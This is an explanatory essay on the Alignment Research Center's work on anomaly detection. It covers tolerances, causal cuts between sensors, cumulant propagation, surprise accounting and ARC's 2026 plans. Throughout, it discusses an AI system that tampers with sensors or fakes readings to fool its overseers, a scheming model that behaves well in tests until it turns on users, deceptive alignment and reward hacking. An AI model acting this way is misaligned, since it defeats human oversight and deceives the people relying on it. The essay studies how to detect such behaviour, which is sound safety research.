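Better sensors can bring the lower limit down. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI system has to put a real strawberry on a plate, and the explanation must cover 99.9999% of the correlation between features such as its shape, colour and flavour. He notes that such an explanation excludes imitation strawberries only if the tests are strict enough that very few fakes pass them in the training data. If one apparent strawberry in a thousand is a fake, an explanation that covers 99.9999% has to include the fakes.

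The complete explanation must also cover enough of the normal behaviour to meet the chosen tolerance. The rough account of the glider world predicts the pattern on about 0.0041% of time steps, while the sensors show it on 0.01%. The account therefore covers only about 41% of the observed patterns, and none of its sub-explanations can cover 99.9%. The scientists could apply the threshold to the explained part alone, but they would then know nothing about the remaining 59%. Anyone judging a proposed tolerance should first ask what share of the normal behaviour the complete explanation covers.

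To find out whether the tolerance ε is too large, the owner can set aside some trusted cases before building the explanation, then run the detector on them. Any flag on these cases is a false alarm. In the four-reason vault, a tolerance of 6% would flag about 5% of them, all trapdoors. If the detector flags nearly everything, she can try again with a much smaller tolerance. If the cause is many equally common reasons, the flags will stop once the tolerance is small enough, but if the search is splitting by cases, they will continue at any tolerance.

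She can also inspect what the detector flags. Xu's simplest version of the method keeps a "white list" of mechanisms seen in training, and adds a new mechanism once people have examined it and found it harmless. To apply this to the tolerance, she would require every sub-explanation to include trapdoors. At 6%, the detector would then flag only D. Xu thinks the approach suits a world that changes slowly enough for people to take their time over each flag.

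A tolerance that used to work can cause many false alarms when conditions change, because ε is a share of the trusted behaviour, not of new cases. If robbers learn to get past the walls and trapdoors come to account for 40% of new successes, a detector with a 6% tolerance and no white list will flag 40% of new successes, although neither the tolerance nor the explanation has changed. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to collect a new trusted set as well as to look for tampering.

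Counting false alarms won't show that a tolerance is too small. The vault's detector flags none of the trusted cases the owner set aside, whether the tolerance is 0.1%, which is a good setting, or 0.001%, which misses tampering. She can tell the two settings apart by listing what each one allows a sub-explanation to leave out. At 0.001% the list is empty, so the detector accepts a faked picture of the diamond as readily as a real diamond protected by a wall.

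## Choosing how far back the explanation reaches

The scientists in the Game of Life example want to detect gliders, whatever produced them. Their two sensors, A and B, are 25 cells apart. In the explanation they find inside their model, gliders set off both sensors forty times as often as coincidence does.

In paulfchristiano's post, the model starts from a random grid with 10% of the cells alive, then applies the rules of the game. The explanation of the pattern has three steps:

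1. The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way.
3. The glider passes A and, 100 steps later, B.

The third step follows from the other two, so the detector only has to check whether those two happened in the new case. A computer can run this check even if the scientists never learn that a glider is made of five cells.

If a glider gun fires a glider past both sensors, the glider is real, but it was not in the starting grid. The explanation's first step fails, so the detector flags the case. The explanation covers both how gliders form and how they travel, but the scientists care only about how they travel.

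Adding glider guns to the trusted set would solve this, but Christiano points out that the scientists may have no trusted examples of them. Guns may appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors in ways that fool the people labelling the data. The vault's owner has the same difficulty with clever defences, because an AI system that can invent a defence she has never seen may also be able to tamper in ways she can't detect. Christiano thinks a detector that rejects unusual gliders could still be useful but would not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

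### Where the two readings meet

Christiano doubts the problem can be fixed with only one sensor, because a picture alone gives no reason to start the explanation at the diamond rather than at the wall or the light.

Adding a pressure plate under the diamond gives us a reason to start the explanation at the diamond. The camera responds to light and the plate to weight, but if we trace both readings back, the first cause they share is the diamond. The Alignment Research Center proposes cutting the explanation there, at the latest common cause of the readings. Two of the three routes in Christiano's diagram, "nobody tried to steal the diamond" and "a clever defence stopped the theft", pass through the safe diamond, so they differ only before the cut. The third, tampering, reaches the camera and the plate without passing through the diamond.

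Xu first described to Filan a simpler way to limit the explanation. It leaves out the part of the AI system that invents plans, and explains only why the predictor expects a given plan to put a diamond on camera. Filan tested this with a hypothetical in which a devil appears and demands a game of chess for the diamond. If the AI has only built walls before, the predictor's reasons for expecting a safe diamond now involve a chess game, whether or not the explanation covers planning. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism, so the explanation has to start later, after the chess game and before the camera.

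### The procedure

The procedure adds two requirements to the worst-case rule. For a new case in which both sensors look good, the detector considers every sub-explanation that

1. covers at least 1 − ε of the joint pattern "the camera and the plate both look good" on the trusted set,
2. covers the camera's good reading in the new case, and
3. covers the plate's good reading in the new case.

From these, the detector picks the one that covers the least of the agreement between the two readings in the new case. If even this one covers the agreement, the case passes. Otherwise, the detector flags it.

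The second and third requirements are new. Under the original rule, a sub-explanation could omit clever defences because they hardly mattered on the trusted set. Now it has to include whatever produced each individual reading, however unusual the cause.

Christiano works through the vault by listing the links that a sub-explanation would keep or drop:

| Link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Yes | Accounts for the ordinary cases |
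| Clever defence → diamond safe | Yes | Accounts for each reading after a defence |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good, and diamond safe → plate looks good | Yes | Accounts for each reading when the diamond is safe |
| Variation in the diamond's safety → the readings agree | Yes | Accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set |
| Tampering → camera looks good, and tampering → plate looks good | Yes | Accounts for each reading after tampering |
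| Variation in tampering → the readings agree | No | Accounts for almost none of the agreement on the trusted set |

Suppose a trapdoor stops the robber. To explain the camera's reading, the sub-explanation has to include the link from the trapdoor to the safe diamond. It already has to include the link from the safe diamond to the sensors agreeing, because of the trusted set. Together these links explain the agreement, so the trapdoor is not flagged even though the trusted set contains no trapdoors.

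After tampering, the sub-explanation can account for the camera through one link and the plate through another. Nothing in the trusted set requires the sub-explanation to connect the two, so it leaves their agreement unexplained and the detector flags the case.

The detector accepts the glider gun in the same way as the trapdoor. An explanation of why B fired has to include a glider that passed A and met no debris, and an explanation of the trusted set has to include that such a glider produces the pattern. If one glider sets off A and another sets off B, a sub-explanation can account for each firing separately, and the detector flags the coincidence. Christiano also hopes to accept a glider that gets through only because a machine clears the debris ahead of it. He thinks the detector is more likely to accept it if the scientists ask for an explanation of the exact 100-step delay, because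 the glider's travel causes the delay regardless of what clears the path.

In Xu's lever example, the procedure accepts levers 1, 2 and 3, which build the wall, and rejects levers 4 and 5, which switch on the sensors. Xu thought it would not really matter if a plan flipped all five. Under the rule as stated, however, the detector could explain each reading by levers 4 and 5, without the wall, and flag the plan even though the diamond is safe. An owner might want that flag, since the plan interferes with her sensors.

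### What the trusted set must contain

The agreement between the sensors has a standard measure, covariance, which compares how often both look good with how often they would if they were independent. Let a be 1 when the camera looks good and 0 when it does not, and let b be the same for the plate. Then

Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]

where E stands for the average over the trusted set. If the diamond is safe in 90% of trusted cases and both sensors follow it exactly, both look good 90% of the time, and

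Cov(a, b) = 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09

If the diamond is safe in every trusted case, the covariance is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Both readings always look good, so assuming they are independent is enough to predict their agreement. A sub-explanation can then drop the link from the diamond to the agreement without explaining any less, and the detector would flag genuine successes along with tampering.

The trusted set therefore has to include cases in which the diamond is gone and both sensors correctly show it. These cases also supply most of the covariance, which is the average product of the two readings' deviations from their means. When the diamond is safe, each reading is 0.1 above its mean, and the product is 0.01. When the diamond is gone, each is 0.9 below, and the product is 0.81:

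0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

So the 10% of cases without a diamond contribute 90% of the covariance. The owner can easily arrange these cases by taking the diamond out herself, without needing a robber or a clever defence.

Having too few honest failures in the trusted set makes the tolerance harder to set. If the diamond is safe in 99.9% of trusted cases, as in the second vault, the covariance is only about 0.001. Suppose the predictor also gives a 0.01% chance to tampering that affects both sensors. The variance of that tampering is about 0.0001, which is roughly 0.1% of the covariance in the first vault and 10% in the second. With a tolerance of 1%, a sub-explanation could drop the tampering in the first vault but not in the second, so the detector would miss it in the second. Someone checking a trusted set should therefore count the honest failures as well as the successes.

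### Agreement in a single case

Covariance describes a collection of cases, but the detector has to assess each case individually. Xu told Filan that it makes little sense to call two sensors correlated on a single data point, so he instead asks why the AND of the sensors is true, meaning why both look good at once.

Some algebra shows how this helps. Let D be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone. Let u be 1 if tampering makes the camera look good when the diamond is gone, and let v be the same for the plate. The camera's reading is D + u and the plate's is D + v. Both look good when the product of the readings is 1:

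(D + u)(D + v) = D² + Dv + uD + uv

In a genuine success, D² is 1 and the other terms are zero. If somebody tampers with both sensors, uv is 1 and the others are zero. On the trusted set uv is almost never 1, so a sub-explanation can drop that term while keeping u and v to account for each reading. The sub-explanation cannot treat the two appearances of D as independent, because in the vault with 90% successes that would lower the predicted rate of two good readings from 90% to 81%.

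The detector must therefore be free to accept that each sensor is on without concluding that both are on. Xu admits that this sounds absurd. In ordinary logic the conclusion would follow, so this makes sense only if an explanation is a list of estimates that someone can include or leave out.

### Why the method relies on cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, a form of heuristic argument, works this way. Christiano and colleagues describe it for calculations built from additions and multiplications of random inputs. The algorithm goes through the calculation one step at a time and estimates the statistics of each new quantity from those of earlier ones.

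The simplest version keeps track only of means. At an addition it adds them, which is exact. At a multiplication it multiplies them, which treats the quantities as independent. This can go badly wrong. If z is a random input with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate for the mean of z × z is 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1. A second version also keeps track of covariances and uses

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y)

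The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, so this estimate is correct.

The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances predict. Higher cumulants extend this to larger groups of quantities. Tracking every cumulant would take far too long, so an explanation lists the ones that matter and the algorithm sets the rest to zero.

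In the vault example, the detector drops the link from tampering to the agreement between the sensors by taking one covariance off the list, and the algorithm then sets that covariance to zero. Christiano thinks cumulant propagation can also show how much of a single case an explanation covers, but he does not know how far this extends to other kinds of heuristic argument.

Setting covariances to zero can produce impossible results. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three quantities, which we can take to be the camera reading X, the diamond's safety Y and the plate reading Z, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the explanation lists a covariance of 0.9 between the diamond and each sensor, but none between the sensors. The algorithm then estimates

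E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2

although a square can never be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which removes the contradiction. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess here, but they know of no efficient equivalent for higher cumulants.

The repair could create a new problem for the detector. It fills in the agreement between two sensors whenever one cause drives both. This is right when the cause is the diamond, but a single act of tampering can also drive both sensors, and the repair would then fill in agreement that the detector has to leave out. A better estimator might therefore be a worse basis for this procedure, unless it can make exceptions for causes that were rare on the trusted set.

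### One plan, one decoy

Filan's objection that a single plan can explain both faked readings applies here, because the plan is a common cause. Xu's answer relies on the assumption that tampering never affects both sensors at once. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* makes a similar-sounding assumption for faults in ordinary datasets.

This 2026 paper treats an explanation as less likely if it needs several mechanisms to fail together. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but a plan can be designed to make two sensors fail together. Xu's version only needs joint tampering to have been rare on the trusted set, not to be unlikely in the new case.

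Decoys are harder to judge. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing detectors in a simulated grid where a robot can push rocks of various colours and weights. Two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate measures weight. The robot can fake the diamond's readings by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object as heavy as the diamond onto the plate. The procedure should flag this case because the readings come from separate objects.

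A single decoy with the right colour and weight sets off all the sensors together. Whether the detector flags it depends on how the predictor represents the decoy. If the predictor represents colour and weight as separate properties, which normally go together because the object is a diamond, a sub-explanation can leave out the forger who matched them, and the detector flags the decoy. If the predictor has a single step for "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate", that step is the latest common cause, and the detector does not flag the decoy. Adding another sensor, such as one that measures heat conduction, would make a successful decoy harder to build.

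The cut can also fall too early. A crude predictor might predict two good readings directly from "nobody tried to steal the diamond", without representing the diamond in between. The latest common cause would then be the absence of a theft, and the detector would again flag every clever defence.

Even a well-placed cut allows new strategies only in the steps before the diamond. The path from the diamond to the sensors must still be the usual one. Filan asked whether the method would flag harmless improvements to the sensors, such as more reliable electronics or healthier people watching the screens. Xu was not sure, but he suggested making such changes slowly and collecting a new trusted set after each one. If the owner adds a sixth camera to five old ones, the detector ignores it until she supplies trusted cases that include it, and she can use the old cameras to check those cases. If she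 replaces all the cameras at once, she may have no way to check the new cases.

### The copied strawberry

In the strawberry-on-a-plate example from paulfchristiano's post, the "sensors" are features such as the fruit's colour and flavour. The method accepts a strawberry that a robot picks in a field, provided the cut works well enough to allow for the unfamiliar robot. It rejects a laboratory imitation, as most people would want.

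The method also rejects an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry. The copy has the right colour and flavour because it has the right atoms, but those properties occur together because a machine copied them. In ordinary strawberries they occur together because the fruit grew from strawberry genes, or because the model starts with strawberries that already have all these properties. The common cause therefore lies further back than the arrangement of atoms on the plate. For the same reason, the method rejects a fruit grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome.

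Christiano at first thought rejecting the atomic copy was a bug, but later decided it was "exactly the right behavior". If he asks an AI system to move him somewhere, he does not want it to kill him and put a perfect replica there. He no longer thinks a particular configuration of atoms is a plausible definition of a strawberry.

His defence is convincing where people care about keeping a particular thing, such as a person or the owner's diamond. It is weaker for a strawberry that somebody only wants to eat, because the fruit from the synthetic genome would do just as well and flagging it would be a false alarm. The owner can't settle this by adding sensors, because the copy passes every physical test. She has to decide whether a replacement would count as success, then check that the cut matches her decision.

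### Development since 2022

The mathematics of cumulant propagation has advanced further than the two-sensor procedure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with wide layers and random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Cumulant propagation was more accurate for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and this held for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs, which is encouraging for a method that must handle rare tampering. But these networks were untrained, and estimating an average does not show why one particular output occurred.

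In its original account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had put the two-sensor procedure mostly on the "backburner" until it knew more about how explanations would work. This position had changed little by 2026. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that explanations should still help people define training objectives by the causes of what they observe. ARC has spent little time developing this idea recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

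## Choosing what the explanation may take as given

An explanation has to take some facts as given, even with a sensible tolerance and a well-placed cut. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "Obama". The full reason includes an election, the economic conditions behind it, and so on back to the Big Bang, but none of that history is inside the network. David Matolcsi therefore treats the pairing as an empirical regularity in the training data, without explaining it further.

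Taking "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" as given would defeat the purpose of the explanation, because this is also true of a scheming model until it turns on its users.

Taking too little as given can also cause false alarms. Suppose the explanation of the vault's good readings traces the camera's power back to the mains. During a power cut, a generator takes over and the diamond stays safe, but the detector raises an alarm because the power no longer comes from the usual source. If the explanation took it as given that the camera has power, the detector would not flag this case. That assumption would be safe, because a camera without power shows nothing. The owner can check each assumption by asking whether somebody could make it false without spoiling the readings.

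### Explaining more than the model knows

Matolcsi illustrates the opposite danger with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. The model uses both facts in its decisions but has not learned a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of the model would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a search rewarded for doing so may end up rediscovering Newton's physics. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model did, and the search might run out of compute before it reached the parts of the model where deception could be hidden.

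Matolcsi reports that ARC hoped for something like explaining only as much as the model itself knows, but he doubts that this has a clear meaning. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network knows. Explaining only the model's thinking, and not its picture of the world, doesn't help either, because the two are hard to separate and the thinking may include a great deal that the model can't account for, just as people can't account for much of their own psychology.

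Choosing what to take as given is harder when the model uses outside tools. An AI system that runs Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and the system's weights don't explain why the interpreter works. An explanation that covers only what the system believes about Python accounts for why the system is confident, but not why it succeeds.

### Counting surprise in bits

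In 2024 the Alignment Research Center described a score that could decide where an explanation stops. Surprise accounting measures how surprising a pattern still is to someone who has the explanation, then adds a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The first term counts the details of the explanation that happened to work out for no further reason. The second measures how unlikely the pattern is by chance, given the explanation.

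ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The table shows how the total falls as somebody notices more of the structure.

| What the explanation points out | Its cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
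| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 outputs takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, to describe. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of matching wires. Knowing the pattern raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%, which saves barely more than 15 bits across all the outputs. The last observation takes 7 bits and completes the explanation. One half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

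This score lets an explanation take brute facts as given. If a network has memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of its answers unless another explanation has a lower total. For example, the table can simply list "Obama" as the word that follows "Barack". Gravity is a harder case because, with enough falling objects in the data, a theory of gravity adds less to the total than listing them all, whether or not the model has learned the theory.

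The score treats rare mechanisms in the same way. Suppose a search for the best explanation covers N cases with good readings, and a certain mechanism produced the readings in a share q of them. Without that mechanism, the explanation gives the good readings in those cases a probability of only p. Describing the mechanism costs k bits and, to keep the sum simple, removes all the surprise in those cases. Adding it lowers the total if

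N × q × log₂(1/p) > k

Suppose p is one in a million, or about 20 bits of surprise, and describing the mechanism takes 500 bits. Including the mechanism then saves as many bits as its description takes once it has explained 25 cases. In the four-reason vault, trapdoors account for 4.99% of the good readings and tampering for 0.01%. Trapdoors therefore enter the best explanation after about 500 good readings, and tampering after 250,000.

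Between those two figures, the best-scoring explanation draws the line where the owner wants it. Beyond 250,000 cases, it includes tampering. Collecting more data of the same kind strengthens the case for including it, because the number of bits saved grows while the number needed to describe the tampering stays fixed. If that description takes only 50 bits, 25,000 cases are enough for the explanation to include tampering. In Xu's lever example, the tampering needs two levers and the wall needs three, so the tampering may well have the shorter description.

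This matters because ARC planned to minimise total surprise throughout the model's training, which would involve far more than 250,000 cases. A search that used only a clean trusted set would avoid actual tampering, but it would still have to account for the small probability the predictor assigns to tampering.

The bit counts are also partly arbitrary. The OR gate adds one bit of surprise because the example compares the circuit with others whose gates are equally likely to be AND or OR, and nobody has found a principled way to choose the comparison. ARC describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

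### Penalties for complexity

A complexity penalty counts each bit of an explanation's length against it. Alek Westover, who has tried to turn anomaly detection into concrete mathematical problems, proposes such penalties to limit an explanation to one mechanism. Suppose a network gives a certain output if A or B is true, and B was never true in training. The explanation "the output occurs when A is true" fits the training data as well as the full account and is shorter, so the penalty selects it. The detector then flags the first case in which only B is true.

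If B is rare but not absent, the result depends on the size of the penalty. Let the penalty multiply the cost of the explanation by λ, and suppose the vault has a million cases and each mechanism takes 500 bits to describe:

- Tampering (100 cases) saves 2,000 bits, so the explanation drops it if λ is above 4.
- Trapdoors (49,900 cases) save 998,000 bits, so they stay until λ is nearly 2,000.
- A guard dog that stopped the robber in 50 cases saves 1,000 bits, so the explanation drops it if λ is above 2.

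Every penalty strong enough to remove tampering also removes the dog and causes false alarms. If there were no dog, almost any penalty between 4 and 2,000 would work. The tolerance had the same limit because it, like the penalty, removes whatever contributes little. The penalty also takes length into account, which would help if tampering were always more complicated than a genuine defence.

Westover's notes leave open how to choose λ, which sets the trade-off between simplicity and completeness. He also worries that the approach relies heavily on the assumption that simple explanations don't cover bad behaviour, which nobody has established. Some computations have no simple explanation. A random decision tree, for example, can't lose much of its detail and still predict anything.

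### Spending a limited budget

ARC's earlier plan limited the search to a fixed percentage of the computation used in training. ARC called the problem of how to use this budget "capacity allocation". In its earlier overview, ARC hoped to concentrate on behaviours with potentially catastrophic consequences and to reward a good explanation only where it bears on them.

Such a search should not break "Obama" down any further. But if a model is scheming, the search should break "it behaves well in tests" into the claims that the model wants power and that behaving well in tests helps it get power. Matolcsi knew of no scoring rule that would do both.

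One commenter on his posts hoped that training could guide this choice. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, already leads models to memorise some facts and derive others. If the search for explanations followed the same pattern, it would not take a deceptive model's good behaviour as given, because the model derives that behaviour from its goals. But gradient descent only has to produce good performance, and a scheming model and an honest one can perform equally well. The search also has to tell them apart, without using up its limited resources on every other detail that doesn't affect performance.

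ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. A weaker but trusted model, given a long time to think, would judge whether an action by the stronger model was catastrophic. The detector would be too slow to run on every action, but researchers could treat the two models as one computation and explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". Ideally, this would direct the search to the parts of the stronger model that matter. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the signal back through the detector.

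### What changed in 2026

ARC now thinks it can do without most of this, according to a 2026 reply to Matolcsi. The reply came from someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, who came back that year as executive director.

ARC used to expect that explanations would have to take some logical facts as given, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns in chess. The reply calls this "scary", because an explanation that takes the value of a queen as given might just as well take it as given that the model tells the truth. ARC's new position is that an explanation should account for everything in a pure computation and take as given only facts about data from an unknown source. In chess, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a particular model's chance of winning against a particular opponent more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

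The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview gives a reason for treating data and models differently. Training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has done this to the facts of nature. Researchers may therefore use samples to learn facts they can't deduce, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. But they may not assume that a model behaves similarly on inputs they have and haven't seen.

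The second rule is strict enough to exclude a record of good behaviour in tests. Suppose a model's input is n bits long, and a rough argument suggests that its output averages 0. Somebody then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the right estimate without further structural evidence is 100/2ⁿ, because the tests count only for the inputs tested.

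The reply's second safeguard is a preference for simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well when asked", treated as a fact about the data, is about as complicated as the model itself. That second fact would mean that the world produces only inputs on which this particular model behaves well, and no sensible learning method would adopt such a hypothesis.

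That is a good answer to deception by the model but a weaker answer to fake sensor data. "The camera's picture comes from the vault" is a simple fact that holds in nearly all the data. ARC wants to learn roughly the same facts about the environment as the AI system does, so if the predictor has learned when pictures are fake, the explanation should include those exceptions. But deciding which facts to learn is still a problem of capacity allocation, as conceded in the reply. A vault's data also come partly from robbers and AI systems, which, unlike nature, may have reasons to fool people.

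### One explanation for many questions

The new plan also changes the role of the explanation, which ARC writes as π. Previously, ARC imagined an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an argument π. It now imagines a family of estimators

G_m(X|π)

where m is the amount of computation available for the estimate. ARC no longer tailors π to a particular X. It would build one π during training to describe the structure of the whole model, then use it for many different questions.

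A network with random weights has no structure to describe, so π can be empty. Cumulant propagation already gives accurate estimates for some such networks. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters. Answering a very specific question, one that takes n bits to specify, may require another n bits of information.

*Competing with sampling* sets a standard for such estimators. If m is the number of times the model could run for the same cost, the requirement is

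average squared error ≤ average variance of the output / m

This is the accuracy people would get by running the model on m random inputs. The averages are over randomly chosen questions because, with only one question, π could meet the standard by stating the answer without describing any structure.

ARC's example of what belongs in π is a circuit with 100 input bits. A rough estimate is that it outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. One possible reason is that different gates use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. This correlation is structure, so π should include it. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π should include the fact that only those 10 bits matter, but not the 49%, which is pure chance. The estimator can find that figure by checking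 all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that the circuit outputs 1 for half of the rest.

So the new plan is to explain only the model's structure and have the estimator handle the part due to chance by calculation. Nobody has to rank the model's behaviours by importance. The drawback is that the explanation is about as large as the model, and ARC accepts that finding it might take as much computation as training did.

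The search would have to run during training, because the structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training produced weights like that, someone who saw only the finished model could not explain it.

### Why a complete explanation does not set the level

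ARC now wants the explanation to take nothing about the model's own computation as given. This does not determine what a detector should flag, because a complete explanation covers tampering too. Under surprise accounting, the explanation only had to describe tampering if it was common enough that describing it removed more surprise than the description added. Now π has to describe tampering as soon as the predictor has learned a way it can happen, such as using a photograph to fool a camera.

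The owner therefore still has to choose a tolerance and a cut. A complete π could help with the tolerance, because it would give the worst-case rule a fixed explanation to remove parts from. But a trillion numbers are not already sorted into walls, trapdoors and tampering, and the definition of G_m provides no way to sort them.

A complete explanation may also be useful without any such sorting. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using the estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated. He expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, although it would never show what the model was trying to do. The vault's owner could similarly estimate the probability that she would find the diamond missing if she opened the vault and tested it by hand. A photograph in front of the lens would raise that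 probability and a trapdoor would not, even if the trusted set contained neither.

This approach requires no choice of granularity, because the question is about the outcome, not the reasons for it. It fails when the investigation would also miss the tampering, as it would miss a perfect replica of the diamond. Christiano thinks people would then have to refer to the causes of their observations, which brings back the choice of granularity.

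### Where the programme stands

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in June 2026 that nobody has turned the detection idea into a well-defined conjecture. He can't begin to say how it would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. In ARC's overview, he lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. He still thinks a working detector would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

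ARC shared Matolcsi's criticisms on its site in May 2025. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, named the three objections he gives the most weight: false positives in anomaly detection, the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities, and the "whole minefield of empirical regularities". He added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of them. After further discussion, Hilton agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

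In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. They do not include a working anomaly detector, so the 10% estimate is weak evidence about whether anyone will solve the problem of granularity. Christiano is also cautious about the alternatives. According to Patel's summary of an interview with him (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

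Christiano's estimate depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives a "less than 50-50" chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

The Hadamard conjecture is a possible counterexample even to the first bet. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but when Matolcsi was at ARC, he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. If it is true for no simple reason, then some facts about pure computation are brute facts, and "explain everything" is too strict a requirement.

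Matolcsi thinks the ambitious version of the programme has about zero chance of succeeding. Christiano sees a significant probability that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the same discussion, he acknowledged that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

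## Working without trusted examples of genuine success

The choices of tolerance, cut and assumptions all depend on the trusted set. Trusted examples can be missing in three ways, and each breaks a different step of the procedure.

### Three kinds of missing examples

In the mildest situation, people can vouch only for easy successes. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be normal, because people would often mislabel plans too complicated for them to follow. The owner can still explain the easy successes correctly. The procedure fails when she checks whether that explanation applies to a new case, because a trapdoor and a faked picture may both fail the check. Moving the cut to the diamond is meant to fix this. She can't always collect harder examples instead, as the glider guns showed.

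How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, says that a detector meant to catch a model turning on its users could perhaps flag every unfamiliar situation and leave it to human overseers. That approach would not work for a detector that has to pick out genuine successes among unfamiliar plans.

In the second situation, the trusted set contains tampering that nobody noticed. The tolerance then has to exceed the share of good readings that come from tampering. Suppose the owner has 1,000 trusted successes and sets the tolerance at 1%, but 30 of the successes are fake. Every sub-explanation must cover 99% of the good readings, so none can leave out all 30 fakes, and the detector will miss the same trick later. With a tolerance of 5%, the detector would catch the trick, but it would also flag trapdoors if they account for 4%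 of the set.

Hidden tampering does more damage in the two-sensor procedure. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of trusted cases, and somebody fakes both readings in another 1%. Both sensors then look good 91% of the time, and their covariance is

0.91 − 0.91² = 0.0819

The variance of the tampering is 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0099, about 12% of the covariance, so the owner would need a tolerance of roughly 12% to exclude tampering that affects only 1% of cases.

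A detector with a tolerance ε is still less affected by labelling mistakes than a reporter is. Christiano and colleagues note that if people ever mislabel a case, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. The detector can work despite mistakes as long as their combined share stays below ε.

The owner can look for some hidden tampering by secretly taking the diamond out and checking whether the readings turn bad. This would expose a camera that always plays a recording, but not tampering that starts only when a robber arrives. She could add more varied cases to the trusted set, but the harder those cases are to understand, the more likely she is to include a fake by mistake. David Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a set that is diverse enough to be useful and contains no misbehaviour.

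In the third situation, nobody can confirm any success, perhaps because nobody can enter the vault. The procedure fails at its first step because the owner has no cases she knows to be normal. She could explain all the good readings together and hope that most are genuine, but the worst-case rule protects whatever produces most of the good readings, and that may be tampering.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 good readings come from a recording and 100 come from the diamond. The table shows what the rule does.

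| Tolerance | What a sub-explanation can leave out | What the detector flags | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neither source | Nothing | 0 | 900 |
| 15% | The diamond | The 100 genuine successes | 100 | 900 |
| 95% | Either source, but not both | Everything | 100 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 15%, the detector wrongly flags the diamond and accepts the recording. No tolerance makes it do the opposite, because the rule uses only their shares. The two-sensor cut does not help either. If the recording drives both sensors, it accounts for most of their agreement, so a sub-explanation has to keep the recording's link to the sensors and can drop the diamond's.

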